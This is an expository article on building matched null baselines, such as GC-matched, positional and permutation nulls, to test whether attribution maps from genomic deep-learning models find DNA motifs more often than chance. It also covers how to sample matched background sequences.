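# Matched null baselines for testing whether model attributions exceed chance

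## What it means for an attribution to exceed chance

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input a score intended to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. Researchers use these scores to argue that a model has learned something real about its subject, for instance that a model of DNA relies on the short patterns where proteins bind. They usually support the argument by showing that the high-scoring parts resemble something specialists already know to matter. Matched null baselines are comparison data that share the simple properties of the real input but lack the effect under test. Analysts use them to estimate how much of the resemblance would appear without that effect. Biologists developed most of these controls for searching DNA, well before deep learning reached the field.

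### A top-scoring stretch of DNA

DNA is a string written in four letters, A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to DNA, and the short pattern that a given factor tends to bind is its motif. The factor CTCF has a motif 19 letters long. Suppose a model reads windows of 512 letters and predicts whether CTCF binds there. An analyst picks a window that CTCF does bind, computes an attribution score for each letter, and finds the 19-letter frame with the largest total score. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how genomics validates its interpretability methods, scored attributions by the fraction of the annotated motif that this frame covers. If the frame covers 10 of the 19 letters, the attribution looks successful.

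The frame has 494 possible starting points. If the scores carry no information about the motif, a simple first assumption is that the frame lands on each starting point equally often. The frame touches the motif from 37 of these points, covers ten or more of its letters from 19, and covers it exactly from one. Under this assumption, an uninformative map touches the motif in 7.5% of windows and covers at least ten letters in 3.8%. Its average coverage, counting misses as zero, is 0.0385.

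An analyst who uses such a map to search 20 windows has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one overlap of ten letters or more. This matters because researchers tend to publish only a few successful cases. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract validation practices from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and one of them checked 100 of the extractions by hand. Nearly half of the studies relied on visual inspection. Most reported one to three successful cases, typically without disclosing how many others the researchers had looked at.

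Averages over many windows are less likely to mislead, provided the chance value is reported with them. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Han and Kim (2026) measured an average coverage of 0.586 for CTCF on their own model. This is about 15 times the chance value of 0.0385 given above, so the CTCF scores clearly carry information about where the motif is. For SP1, which has a 15-letter annotated motif, they measured 0.009 against a chance value of 0.030, which is no better than placing a frame at random.

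### Where the scores come from

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a model $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. DNA models usually read each letter as four numbers, a one for the letter present and zeros for the rest, so the analyst reduces the four attributions at each position to one score.

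Gradient-based scores measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly, and often multiply that rate by the input value. Integrated gradients adds up these rates along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. In-silico mutagenesis replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three and records how much the prediction changes, which requires 1,536 altered sequences for a 512-letter window.

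These procedures measure different things, and some of them are noisy. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that a gradient treats the input as continuous, while real DNA has no letter partway between A and G. Part of the gradient therefore describes inputs that cannot exist, and this part appears in the attribution map as noise. Zhou and colleagues ran five methods on the same trained models and found that the average rank correlation between any two methods stayed below 0.4, so where a map peaks depends a good deal on how it was computed. Every map peaks somewhere, even one of pure noise, so the existence of a top-scoring stretch is not evidence that an attribution exceeds chance.

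### Null models and p-values

The CTCF calculation has every part of a statistical test. The test statistic is a number computed from the data that tends to be larger when the effect being tested is present. Here it is the fraction of the motif covered. The null model is a procedure that generates data without the effect, such as placing the frame at a random start. The null distribution is the set of values the statistic takes on such data. Of the 494 possible starts, 457 give zero, 37 cover at least part of the motif, and only one of those covers all of it. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a value at least as large as the one observed. For ten letters out of 19, it is 19/494, or 0.038. Most null models are too complicated for an exact count, so analysts draw random samples and estimate the p-value as the share that match or exceed the observed value, with a small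 correction for the finite number of draws.

A p-value is always relative to its null model. The value 0.038 comes from comparing the map with a frame placed uniformly at random across the window. The comparison doesn't cover frames placed more often near the middle of the window or in GC-rich stretches, and either bias could arise without any knowledge of CTCF.

Biologists first met this difficulty when studying enrichment, where a pattern occurs more often in a chosen set of sequences than in a comparison set. *oPOSSUM-3* (Kwon, Arenillas and colleagues, 2012), a tool for finding enriched motifs, offers two test statistics. A Z-score compares the number of letters in predicted binding sites between the two sets, and a score from Fisher's exact test compares the number of sequences with at least one site. Although both formulas are standard, Kwon and colleagues do not regard them as appropriate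 significance tests, because the procedures do not fully account for the non-random properties of genomes. For the same reason, Khan, Riudavets Puig and colleagues (2020) argue in *BiasAway* that an accurate analysis needs a comparison set that represents an adequate null hypothesis and ideally matches the composition of the sequences under study.

### How composition imitates a motif

Composition is an input's simple content, such as its letter frequencies, regardless of order. For DNA, the usual summary is GC content, the share of letters that are G or C. GC content affects motif counts more than most people would guess.

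Take GGGCGG, the core of the pattern that SP1 binds. Suppose the letters of a sequence are independent, with G and C equally common. At 40% GC, close to the average of the human genome, each G or C has probability 0.2, and the chance that GGGCGG begins at a given position is

$$0.2^6 = 0.000064.$$

At 60% GC each has probability 0.3, and the chance is

$$0.3^6 = 0.000729,$$

which is 11 times higher. A window of 500 letters has 495 positions where a six-letter pattern can start, so the expected number of hits on one strand is about 0.03 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Across 1,000 windows that makes 32 hits against 361. DNA has two strands, and counting both roughly doubles each figure without changing the ratio.

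An analyst who compares 1,000 windows at 60% GC with 1,000 ordinary windows at 40% will find a large enrichment of GGGCGG even if the letters are random and no protein is involved. A GC content of 60% is realistic, since Han and Kim measured 58% in the 512-letter windows around SP1 sites. Much smaller gaps also matter. Going from 40% to 45% GC already doubles the expected count of GGGCGG, and *TFmotifView*, a web tool for motif analysis, warns users when the median GC content of their regions and controls differs by more than five percentage points.

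Real sequences can make this worse because their letters are not independent. GGGCGG contains the pair CG, which is scarce across most of the human genome but common in many promoters, the stretches where genes begin. *Transcriptional regulatory control of mammalian nephron progenitors revealed by multi-factor cistromic analysis*, a study of kidney development, corrected for a version of this problem. Promoters are rich in G and C, so they yielded GC-rich motifs at a higher rate than motifs rich in T and A. The study therefore compared its regions with random ones at the same distances from the starts of genes.

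The same confound affects attributions, which can amplify it. If a classifier has learned only that bound windows contain a lot of G and C, a perfectly accurate attribution will give high scores to those letters, and the top-scoring stretches will be richer in them than the surrounding window. In a stretch that is 80% GC, GGGCGG begins at a given position with probability $0.4^6$, or about 0.004. That is nearly six times the rate for a 60% window and 64 times the rate for a 40% one. An analyst who sees the SP1 pattern under the peaks and concludes that the model has learned SP1 binding has misinterpreted an accurate attribution.

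### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" causes real confusion in this area, because the literature on attribution had already given it another job. In integrated gradients the baseline is an input: a black image for a vision model, a vector of zeros for a text model, something on which the prediction is neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues write it as $x'$ and define the score of input number $i$ as

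$$(x_i - x_i') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a one-variable example of why integrated gradients needs a baseline. The function $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, although the output would drop to 0 if $x$ were 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline $x' = 0$ to $x = 2$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. For any model $F$ the method applies to, the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

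An attribution method's baseline, better called the reference input, sets the zero point from which the method measures contributions. Changing it can change the scores, but no choice of reference input shows whether the scores align with a motif more often than they would by chance. Testing that requires a null distribution, which is separate from the attribution method.

A reference input and a null distribution are easiest to confuse when the reference input is random. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes uniform random noise as an alternative to the all-zero reference, partly because input values near zero can never receive a noticeable score when the reference is zero. A random sequence used this way takes the place of $x'$ in the formula and helps produce one score for the real input. To obtain a null distribution,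 the analyst would instead substitute many random sequences for $x$, run the complete analysis on each, and collect the resulting test statistics.

Current papers use "baseline" for both a reference input and a null distribution, and sometimes for a third thing. When Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing importance scores with "random baselines", they mean a null. Han and Kim use "masking baseline" for a model's prediction on an input with every letter masked, which they check before interpreting any test that deletes letters step by step. The terms "reference input" and "null distribution" are clearer, though longer.

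### Three questions, three nulls

"Does this attribution exceed chance?" is too vague to test because it covers at least three separate questions. A null model that suits one can be useless for the others.

An attribution can exceed chance in its content, meaning that the flagged letters resemble the motif more than the composition of the input alone would produce. To test this, the null has to keep the composition and destroy the motif. Shuffled copies of the sequence can do this, and so can real stretches of genome with the same GC content. How much structure the null keeps is a choice, and nulls that keep more generally give larger p-values.

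A control for a model's predictions may not test whether its attributions exceed chance. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* applied a large DNA model to mutations that switch on the gene *TAL1* in a form of leukaemia, and compared most of them with shuffled mutations of the same length. The real mutations produced larger predicted increases in the gene's activity. For one of them, in-silico mutagenesis also highlighted a motif for the protein MYB and a second motif, resembling those of the ETS family, whose role is unknown. The shuffled controls are relevant to the predicted activity, but they do not show how often a highlighted stretch would resemble some known motif by chance. This matters little for MYB, because earlier research had already found its motif at that site. It matters more for the ETS-like motif, because motifs of that family share a core of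 only four letters, GGAA, and a random 80-letter stretch at 40% GC contains about 0.55 copies of it on average, counting both strands.

Datasets usually centre each window on the binding site, so motifs cluster near the middle, and a map that peaks in the middle of every window will find many of them without using the sequence. Shuffling the sequence does not measure this advantage, so the analyst needs a positional null, which draws its guesses from the places where motifs tend to lie. For CTCF, Han and Kim put the expected coverage at 0.070 under such a null, compared with 0.0385 when every start is equally likely. Their measured coverage of 0.586 is well above both values, so position alone does not explain the CTCF result.

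Neither comparison shows that training affected the scores. A network's architecture and an attribution method's arithmetic can produce structured maps by themselves, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods returned plausible explanations for networks with random weights. To test whether a result depends on what the model learned, the analyst runs the same method on the same input, using a copy of the model with its learned content removed.

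An attribution can exceed chance under one null but not under another. For example, when the SP1 site sits inside a GC-rich patch, the earlier classifier that has learned only to detect G and C may place its top-scoring stretch on the site more often than position predicts. The effect may also vanish when random weights replace the trained ones, because the preference for G and C came from training. Only a null that reproduces the GC-rich patch without the motif would show that the model has learned nothing specific to SP1.

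## Choosing which properties the null should keep

To build a GC-rich patch without the SP1 motif, the analyst has to decide which properties of the real sequence to keep in the null data and which to randomize. Every null model, however simple, requires this choice. For example, placing a frame uniformly at random keeps only the lengths of the window and the frame.

The choice of which properties the null keeps can greatly change a result. De, Pedersen and Kechris (2013) point out in *The dilemma of choosing the ideal permutation strategy while estimating statistical significance* that many features lie non-randomly along the genome. Different ways of permuting such data (reordering it at random) can produce different null distributions. In an extreme case, *A new permutation strategy of pathway-based approach for genome-wide association study* simulated genetic markers with no effect on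 a trait, then tested 166 pathways (sets of genes that work together) for association with that trait. Permuting the samples gave 4 false positives, permuting the markers gave 9, and permuting the genes gave roughly 100.

### Ordering null models by what they preserve

*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve, 2015) proposes ordering null models by how much of the data they preserve. One version treats a null model as a set of allowed rearrangements of the data. Model A preserves more than model B if B allows every rearrangement that A allows, and others.

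The SP1 core GGGCGG shows how a null has fewer sequences to choose from as it keeps more properties. Its letters have six distinct orders, because the C can stand in any of six places. Four of these orders also keep the count of every adjacent letter pair, and two keep the count of every three-letter word. Only GGGCGG itself keeps the count of every four-letter word. If all allowed orders are equally likely, the null returns the original pattern with probability 1/6 when it keeps only letter counts, 1/4 when it keeps pair counts, 1/2 when it keeps three-letter counts, and 1 when it keeps four-letter counts. These are also the p-values for finding the pattern intact.

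P-values are usually larger when the null model preserves more, a tendency Ferkingstad and colleagues call the null complexity principle. They don't present it as a theorem, so an analyst who wants to rely on it has to show that it holds for their problem.

### Why preserving clusters raises p-values

Much of the explanation concerns features that cluster. Let $X_i$ be 1 if letter $i$ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be a fixed number, such as 1 for letters inside a gene and 0 for the rest. The test statistic is

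$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i X_i,$$

which here is the number of feature letters inside genes, divided by the length $n$. If every letter has the feature with the same probability $\lambda$, then

$$E(T) = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i y_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j y_i y_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j).$$

Clustering does not change the mean of the null distribution, because the mean does not depend on covariances. The variance is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of letters inside genes. Covariances between different letters are close to zero when the null scatters the feature at random, but they are positive for nearby letters when the null keeps the clusters. Genes are long enough that most nearby pairs lie in the same gene and are included in the sum. Keeping the clusters therefore widens the null distribution around the same mean, so more of its values exceed an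 observed value in the upper tail.

High-scoring letters often have high-scoring neighbours, and a null that ignores this clustering can make the p-value too small. Suppose a regulatory annotation covers half of a long window, and an attribution map flags 60 letters, 40 of them inside the annotation. A null that scatters 60 letters independently puts 30 inside on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, and the p-value is 0.007. Now suppose the flagged letters form 12 runs of five, each lying wholly inside or wholly outside the annotation. A null that moves whole runs has the same average of 30 but a standard deviation of 8.7. The 40 letters inside the annotation make up 8 of the 12 runs, and the p-value is 0.19.

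### Exceptions to the principle

Ferkingstad and colleagues use coin tosses to show how the principle can fail. Someone tosses a coin many more than 100 times and asks whether the first 100 tosses contain too many heads. One null reorders individual tosses, while a stricter one reorders consecutive pairs, which keeps any correlation within a pair.

Suppose the coin lands heads half the time overall and the first 100 tosses contain 60 heads. Reordering single tosses gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the two tosses in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, reordering pairs gives 0.06, consistent with the principle. If the correlation is −0.5, the two tosses tend to differ, so the number of heads varies less and reordering pairs gives 0.004. Reordering pairs is the stricter null, and we should prefer it in both cases because preserving the correlation makes the null more accurate, even though this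 doesn't always raise the p-value.

In genomics the correlation is usually positive. Ferkingstad and colleagues measured clustering in several large collections of genomic data, including transcription factor binding sites, and found very few data sets in which the features repelled each other.

Grouped data can also violate the principle. In *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?*, Kim and Kim (2026) study a test that compares the means of treated and untreated units when units fall into groups with different averages. They prove that permuting the labels only within groups gives the test higher power, or a better chance of detecting a real effect, than permuting them across all units. The within-group null preserves more because its permutations are a subset of all permutations, yet here it tends to give the smaller p-value.

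For example, suppose 100 GC-rich windows have an average attribution score of 4 and 100 GC-poor windows have an average of 0. The standard deviation is 1 within each group, and a protein binds half of the windows in each. If bound windows score 0.3 higher than unbound ones, permuting the labels across all 200 windows gives a p-value of 0.17. Permuting within the groups gives 0.017, because the gap between the groups no longer adds to the spread of the null distribution. Permuting across all windows is conservative here because binding is equally common in both groups. If most bound windows were GC-rich, the gap would inflate the observed difference, and permuting across all windows would produce false positives.

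### Binding sites inside genes

Ferkingstad and colleagues tested the principle in most detail on the transcription factor MitF. They asked whether its binding sites fall inside genes more often than expected, testing each of 73 chromosome bands (regions a few million letters long) separately. A null that placed the sites uniformly and independently gave significant results in 9 bands after correction for multiple testing. When they instead permuted the distances between neighbouring sites, which preserves much of the clustering, no band remained significant. In band q25.1, the p-value rose from below 0.0005 to 0.1.

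This comparison alone can't show which null is right, since a test that never rejected anything would also have removed the 9 bands. Ferkingstad and colleagues therefore simulated points and segments independently, so that every rejection was an error. When the points clustered, tests using the uniform null rejected 17 of 100 true null hypotheses with an analytic formula and 19 of 100 with random sampling, even after correction for multiple testing. Tests using a null that preserved the distances between points made no false rejections. Clustering the segments instead of the points caused no false rejections under any null, so the structure of one feature can matter much more than that of the other.

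They also tested the real MitF sites against simulated segments unrelated to MitF. The test rejected the uniform null in 1 of the 73 bands. When they kept only the 14 bands with at least ten sites, it rejected the uniform null in 4, so restricting the test to bands with more data clearly did not fix that null. The test did not reject the distance-preserving null in any band in either analysis.

A null that avoids false positives might be useless if it also hid real effects, but the distance-preserving null did not hide all of them. Ferkingstad and colleagues tested 47 transcription factors for binding inside enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, and some factors reached the lowest attainable p-value of 0.0001 under both nulls. When they pooled all the factors' sites, the association was significant at 0.00001 under both nulls. Wherever the two nulls disagreed about a factor,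 the distance-preserving one gave the higher p-value.

### Histone marks and repeats

Sandve, Gundersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Genomic HyperBrowser*, describe a web tool that makes the user choose what to preserve before it computes a p-value. Their main illustration compares two features of mouse chromosome 17. H3K27me3 is a chemical mark, associated with gene repression, on the proteins that DNA winds around. SINEs are short sequences that recur in very many copies across the genome. Earlier research had found that regions with the mark are rich in SINEs. Sandve and colleagues tested whether the two overlap letter by letter, in 19 bins of about five million letters each. The number of significant bins depended on the null:

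| Feature that the null randomises | Keeps only the total letters covered | Also keeps segment lengths | Also keeps the gaps between segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3K27me3 | 10 of 19 | 1 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| SINE | 10 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Both | 10 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The null that keeps only the total treats neighbouring letters as independent, which is unrealistic for segments, so the 10 significant bins are weak evidence of overlap. Choosing among the other nulls is harder, and Sandve and colleagues conclude that the evidence for overlap is not strong. They also warn that p-values do not necessarily rise as each null preserves more than the one before.

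In the table, the result also depends on which feature the null randomises. When the null preserves lengths and gaps, moving the histone marks leaves no significant bins, while moving the SINEs leaves four. Ferkingstad and colleagues recommend randomising the feature with the simpler structure and leaving the more complex one intact. In their MitF analysis, moving the genes gave higher p-values than moving the binding sites. An analyst comparing attribution peaks with annotated motifs has the same choice between moving the peaks and moving the annotations.

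The overlap had a p-value of 0.0001 when tested over the whole chromosome, but it was not significant in any single bin under the same null. Sandve and colleagues suggest that this could be because the density of H3K27me3 varies considerably along the chromosome. Two features that are common in the same broad regions will overlap across the chromosome more than expected by chance, even without any attraction at close range. Testing bin by bin holds the regional density roughly fixed, but it also leaves less data in each test, so some of the disagreement may come from lost power.

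Other studies preserve clusters by moving larger pieces of the data. *Elusive Copy Number Variation in the Mouse Genome* used a rotational permutation because the regions it studied were clustered, and placing them one at a time would have destroyed the clusters. *Lineage-Specific Genome Architecture Links Enhancers and Non-coding Disease Variants* combined neighbouring regions into blocks before permuting, because correlation between neighbours had inflated the variance of its statistic. Bioconductor's *Generating genomic null ranges via block bootstrap for overlap statistics* (2021) resamples blocks within large segments of similar feature density, which keeps regional differences as well as clusters.

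### When a preserved property moves the centre

Clustering changes the width of a null distribution, while composition mainly shifts its centre, which is often the larger problem for motif searches. In the earlier example, windows at 60% GC contain 361 copies of GGGCGG, about 11 times the 32 in ordinary windows but no more than expected from a GC-matched background.

Sandve and colleagues found a similar effect in yeast. They asked whether the two strands of DNA tend to separate, or melt, at the edges of exons, the parts of a gene that remain in its final RNA copy. When they placed exon edges uniformly at random, the association had p-values below 0.0005 in separate tests of each chromosome. When they made the placement probability depend on the surrounding GC content, the association remained significant on only one chromosome. Yeast exons are richer in G and C than the surrounding DNA,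 and Sandve and colleagues conclude that this difference may explain the whole association.

### Matching too much

The yeast result also shows how matching can remove a real effect. G and C pair more strongly than A and T, so GC content largely determines where DNA melts. A null that holds GC content fixed tests only the part of the melting pattern that GC content doesn't explain. If cells did use melting to recognise the edges of exons, GC content would be part of the mechanism, and the matched test would miss most of it. The test is still good for the narrower question of whether melting adds anything beyond GC content.

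The same mistake is possible with attributions. A GC-matched test may find nothing for the earlier classifier, which has learned only to detect G and C. That is the correct result for SP1, but it would be wrong to conclude that the attribution is meaningless, because the model does use GC content. Testing whether it does requires inputs in which GC content varies.

If the null is matched over a short window, the motif's own letters strongly affect the property being matched. Suppose 13 of the 15 letters in an SP1 site are G or C, and the surrounding DNA is 40% GC. A 30-letter window around the site is then 63% GC. Under the independent-letter model, a background at 63% contains GGGCGG at about 16 times the rate of the surrounding DNA, so the motif raises the chance rate it is compared against. In a 512-letter window, the site raises GC content only to 41.4% and the GGGCGG rate by about 22%.

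Even a property that has nothing to do with the effect can restrict a null too much. Ferkingstad and colleagues note that a null preserving every feature of the data leaves only the data itself, so no test is possible. In less extreme cases, the number of allowed arrangements limits how small the p-value can be. With ten equally likely arrangements, including the observed one, it cannot fall below 0.1. A similar limit affected *Exonic enhancers are a widespread class of dual-function regulatory elements*, which moved each regulatory region to a random place on the same chromosome, matching its length and GC range. In the compact genomes of the fruit fly and the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, regulatory regions cover so much of the DNA that they have little room to move, and the paper advises caution about its results for both species.

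As general approaches, Ferkingstad and colleagues suggest either taking the largest p-value across the candidate nulls or using the most restricted null that still leaves enough freedom for an efficient test. They expect the two to coincide in most cases. Both are sensible protection against false positives, but Kim and Kim prove that they can diverge, and in the yeast example the more restricted null tests a different claim. It is safer to start with the claim being tested and choose the null's properties to fit it.

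### Reading a non-significant result

A non-significant result means that the null fairly often produces values at least as large as the observed one. This can happen for two reasons with very different implications, and the p-value alone doesn't distinguish them.

If the centre of the null distribution has moved up to the observed value, the preserved properties are enough to produce the result, as with the 361 copies of GGGCGG at 60% GC. A specific effect could still exist, but the data are not evidence of one. If the distribution has only widened, there are too few data to decide. In the example with 12 runs of flagged letters, the observed value exceeds the null mean by 10 letters under both nulls. With a standard deviation of 8.7, that excess is compatible with no association or a strong one. Analysts should therefore report the observed value and the mean and standard deviation of the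 null distribution beside the p-value.

Sandve and colleagues found it informative to compare several nulls. If a result disappears once the null preserves GC content, the analyst knows to examine GC content next. The analyst should still choose the main null in advance, because anyone who tries six nulls can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

### From the claim to the null

The null should keep any property that could produce the result without the claimed effect, and vary any property that is part of that effect.

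Placing one protein's binding sites anywhere in the genome is too lenient a null for testing whether two proteins tend to bind together, because many proteins bind in the same accessible stretches. *Poverlap* (brentp, 2013), a program for testing overlaps, can instead move the sites only among places where some other protein binds. An example in its documentation uses this null for CTCF and RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The real data had 31,572 overlaps, and ten random placements averaged 29,895. The real count exceeded all ten, but was only about 6% above their average, so most of the overlap needs no explanation specific to this pair.

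The table below applies the rule to the claims that come up most often.

| Claim | Hold fixed | Randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution peaks fall on the motif more often than randomly placed peaks would | Window length, number of peaks, length of each run of high scores | Where the runs lie |
| The map finds the motif better than position alone predicts | The above, and how often motifs lie at each position | Where the runs lie, drawn from those positions |
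| Flagged letters resemble the motif more than composition predicts | Length and composition of each input, the trained model, the attribution method | The order of the letters, or the choice of real region |
| A set of regions is enriched for a motif | Region lengths, GC content, distance from the starts of genes | Which regions belong to the set |
| Two genomic features coincide at close range | Number, lengths and spacing of the segments, regional density | The alignment between the two features |
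| Two proteins bind together more than their shared preference for accessible DNA predicts | The sites of one protein, and the full list of places where proteins bind | Which of those places the other protein occupies |
| The model relies on GC content | Window length, position, motifs present | GC content |
| The scores depend on what the model learned | The input, the architecture, the attribution method | The model's weights |

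## Sampling matched background sequences

Genomic sequences with matching composition keep features that shuffled copies lose, such as repeated elements and local changes in GC content. However, the genome has a limited number of matching sequences, and some may contain the binding sites under study.

The foreground is the set of sequences under study. To build a matched background, the analyst defines a pool of eligible sequences, removes the foreground and any unusable regions, chooses the properties to match, draws from the pool, and checks the match.

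### Defining the pool

The pool should contain only regions that could have entered the foreground. Many foregrounds come from ChIP-seq, an experiment that sequences the DNA fragments bound to one protein. Software aligns the fragments to a reference genome and reports a peak wherever many of them overlap. A region where fragments can't align can never produce a peak, so the pool should exclude it.

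Assembly gaps, stretches that the reference genome records as the letter N because their sequence is unknown, are the clearest case. To test the effect of ignoring them, Domanska, Kanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the gaps*, paired 100 real sets of histone-mark regions with simulated sets that also avoided the gaps but were otherwise unrelated, so every significant overlap was a false positive. When the null model could place regions inside gaps, 87 of the 100 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. When it excluded the gaps, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be. Gaps make up about 5% of a newer version of the reference genome, down from 7.6%, but ignoring them still produced false positives in 83 of 95 tests.

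Even these small gaps can make chance overlap look significant. Two unrelated sets confined to the remaining 92.4% of the genome overlap about 8% more than this null predicts. If the null predicts that 1,000 of 50,000 regions will overlap the other set, with a standard deviation of 31, the real count will average 1,082, which is 2.6 standard deviations too high. With only 500 regions, the same bias adds less than one overlap. Domanska and colleagues likewise conclude that the problem is worst for large sets, and they point out that it arises only when both sets avoid the same regions.

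Ignoring gaps can reverse a conclusion. *Efficient Analysis of Annotation Colocalization Accounting for Genomic Contexts* re-examined the overlap between exons and copy-number losses, stretches of DNA missing from some people's genomes. Exons appeared enriched for losses when the analysis ignored gaps, but depleted once it accounted for them.

Gaps in a background are easy to find because they contain Ns. Regions of low mappability are harder to spot because they consist of ordinary letters. Their sequence also occurs elsewhere in the genome, so a short fragment has no unique place to align. Worsley Hunt, Mathelier and colleagues (2014), in *Improving analysis of transcription factor binding sites within ChIP-Seq data*, built one background pool only from regions where 36-letter fragments align uniquely, and another from accessible DNA. The accessible pool suits a narrower claim, for example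 that a model can tell CTCF sites from other accessible regions.

The analyst then removes every pool window that overlaps the foreground. If the foreground comes from chromosomes held out of training, the pool should come from those chromosomes too. Otherwise the comparison mixes held-out sequences with training sequences.

### Choosing what to match

Length and GC content are almost always worth matching, because both change how many motif copies appear by chance. Distance to the nearest gene matters when the foreground is concentrated near promoters. Mappability may still need matching after the worst regions are removed, since peaks are easier to detect where more fragments align.

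A shared label such as "promoter" is a poor substitute for measuring these properties. *Rigorous and thorough bioinformatic analyses of olfactory receptor promoters* (Young, Luche and Trask, 2011) found that the DNA around the starts of mouse smell-receptor genes averages 36.4% GC, compared with about 42% for the whole mouse genome. Many other promoters are rich in G and C. A background matched only on distance to the start of a gene could therefore make AT-rich motifs look enriched in these genes' promoters.

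Matching GC content does not balance repeats either. Worsley Hunt and colleagues examined mouse peaks for TBP, a protein that binds a motif called the TATA box. SINE repeats appeared in 14.1% of the peaks and 5.2% of the GC-matched controls. The motifs of many other proteins also appeared enriched, each at its own distance from the centre of the peak. They attributed this to copies of one repeat having the same sequence. An analyst who wants to claim that these proteins bind together should therefore match repeat content, but if the claim is that TBP binds near SINEs, matching it would remove the effect.

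### Drawing from a GC histogram

Histogram matching is the simplest way to draw a background. The analyst divides GC content into bins, counts the foreground windows in each bin, and draws the same number of pool windows, or a fixed multiple of it, from that bin. The table gives an example with 100 foreground windows and a pool of 10,000.

| GC content | Foreground | Pool | Random draw of 100, on average | Matched draw of 100 |
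|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 40–50% | 30 | 3,500 | 35 | 30 |
| 50–60% | 40 | 1,200 | 12 | 40 |
| 60–70% | 18 | 290 | 2.9 | 18 |
| 70–80% | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 |

Suppose each window has 512 letters and lies at the centre of its bin. Under the independent-letter model used earlier, the foreground is expected to contain 24.5 copies of GGGCGG on one strand by chance. The random draw is expected to contain 7.5, so comparing the two gives a false enrichment of more than threefold. The matched draw is also expected to contain 24.5, which removes the false enrichment.

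Windows in the same bin can still differ in GC content, so bin width matters. The chance rate of GGGCGG rises by 10% between 60% and 61% GC, and by 62% between 60% and 65%. If the foreground windows are near the top of a five-point bin and the pool windows are near the bottom, much of the bias remains. Narrower bins reduce this bias but are harder to fill.

### When a bin runs short

A larger background gives a more precise estimate of the chance rate, so analysts often draw several windows for each foreground window. Ten per foreground window would require 20 windows from the top bin of the example, which has only ten. The analyst could:

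- Draw five per foreground window in every bin. This keeps the match but gives a smaller background.
- Borrow from the 60–70% bin. Those windows contain 0.60 copies of GGGCGG on average instead of 1.41, so the background rate will be too low.
- Use some windows more than once. This keeps the GC distribution but adds no new information.
- Leave out the two most GC-rich foreground windows. The result then applies only to windows below 70% GC.

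Drawing fewer background windows is usually best, as long as every bin can supply at least one per foreground window. If a bin is empty, the analyst must either borrow from another bin or leave foreground windows out. Davis, Mu and colleagues (2023) warn users of *matchRanges*, a tool for drawing matched regions, that the foreground and the pool must share features in every stratum being matched. A foreground window with no counterpart in the pool is a reason to narrow the claim, and the analyst should report how many there were.

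### Matching several properties at once

Matching by histogram becomes impractical as more properties are added. Twenty GC bins and ten length bins make 200 cells, and ten bins for distance to a gene bring the total to 2,000. A pool of 10,000 windows then averages five per cell, and many cells will be empty.

Nearest-neighbour matching avoids bins by pairing each foreground window with the most similar window in the pool. The analyst first divides each property by its standard deviation to put them all on a common scale. For example, a foreground window might have 63% GC and lie 2,000 letters from a gene. One candidate has 51% GC and lies at the same distance, while another has 62% GC and lies 4,000 letters away. In raw units the first candidate is closer, with a difference of 12 compared with about 2,000 for the second. But if the standard deviations are 8 points of GC and 20,000 letters,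 the first is 1.5 units away and the second only 0.16. A maximum allowed distance, often called a caliper, prevents bad matches when no good one exists.

Propensity-score matching reduces all the properties to one number. The analyst combines the foreground and the pool and fits a logistic regression that predicts which of the two a window came from. For properties $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the score is the predicted probability that the window belongs to the foreground:

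$$e(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)\big)}.$$

The analyst then draws pool windows whose scores resemble those of the foreground. Davis, in *Introduction to matchRanges*, describes three ways to do this, including nearest-neighbour matching and stratified sampling. Nearest-neighbour matching takes the pool window with the closest score to each foreground window and may take the same pool window repeatedly. Stratified sampling starts with very narrow score bins, draws the matches it can find, removes those windows from the pool, and repeats with wider bins until every foreground window has a match.

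Rejection sampling accepts each pool window with a probability that depends on how common its score is in the foreground relative to the pool. In the GC table, with GC content in place of the score, the top bin holds 2% of the foreground and 0.1% of the pool, a ratio of 20, and the bottom bin has a ratio of 0.2. Dividing every ratio by 20 gives an acceptance probability of 1 in the top bin and 0.01 in the bottom bin. About 500 pool windows are accepted, in the same proportions as the foreground. If the top bin had one pool window instead of ten, only about 50 would be accepted, too few to match 100 foreground windows. Davis warns that rejection sampling can be unstable when the pool is not much larger than the foreground, and recommends stratified sampling in that case.

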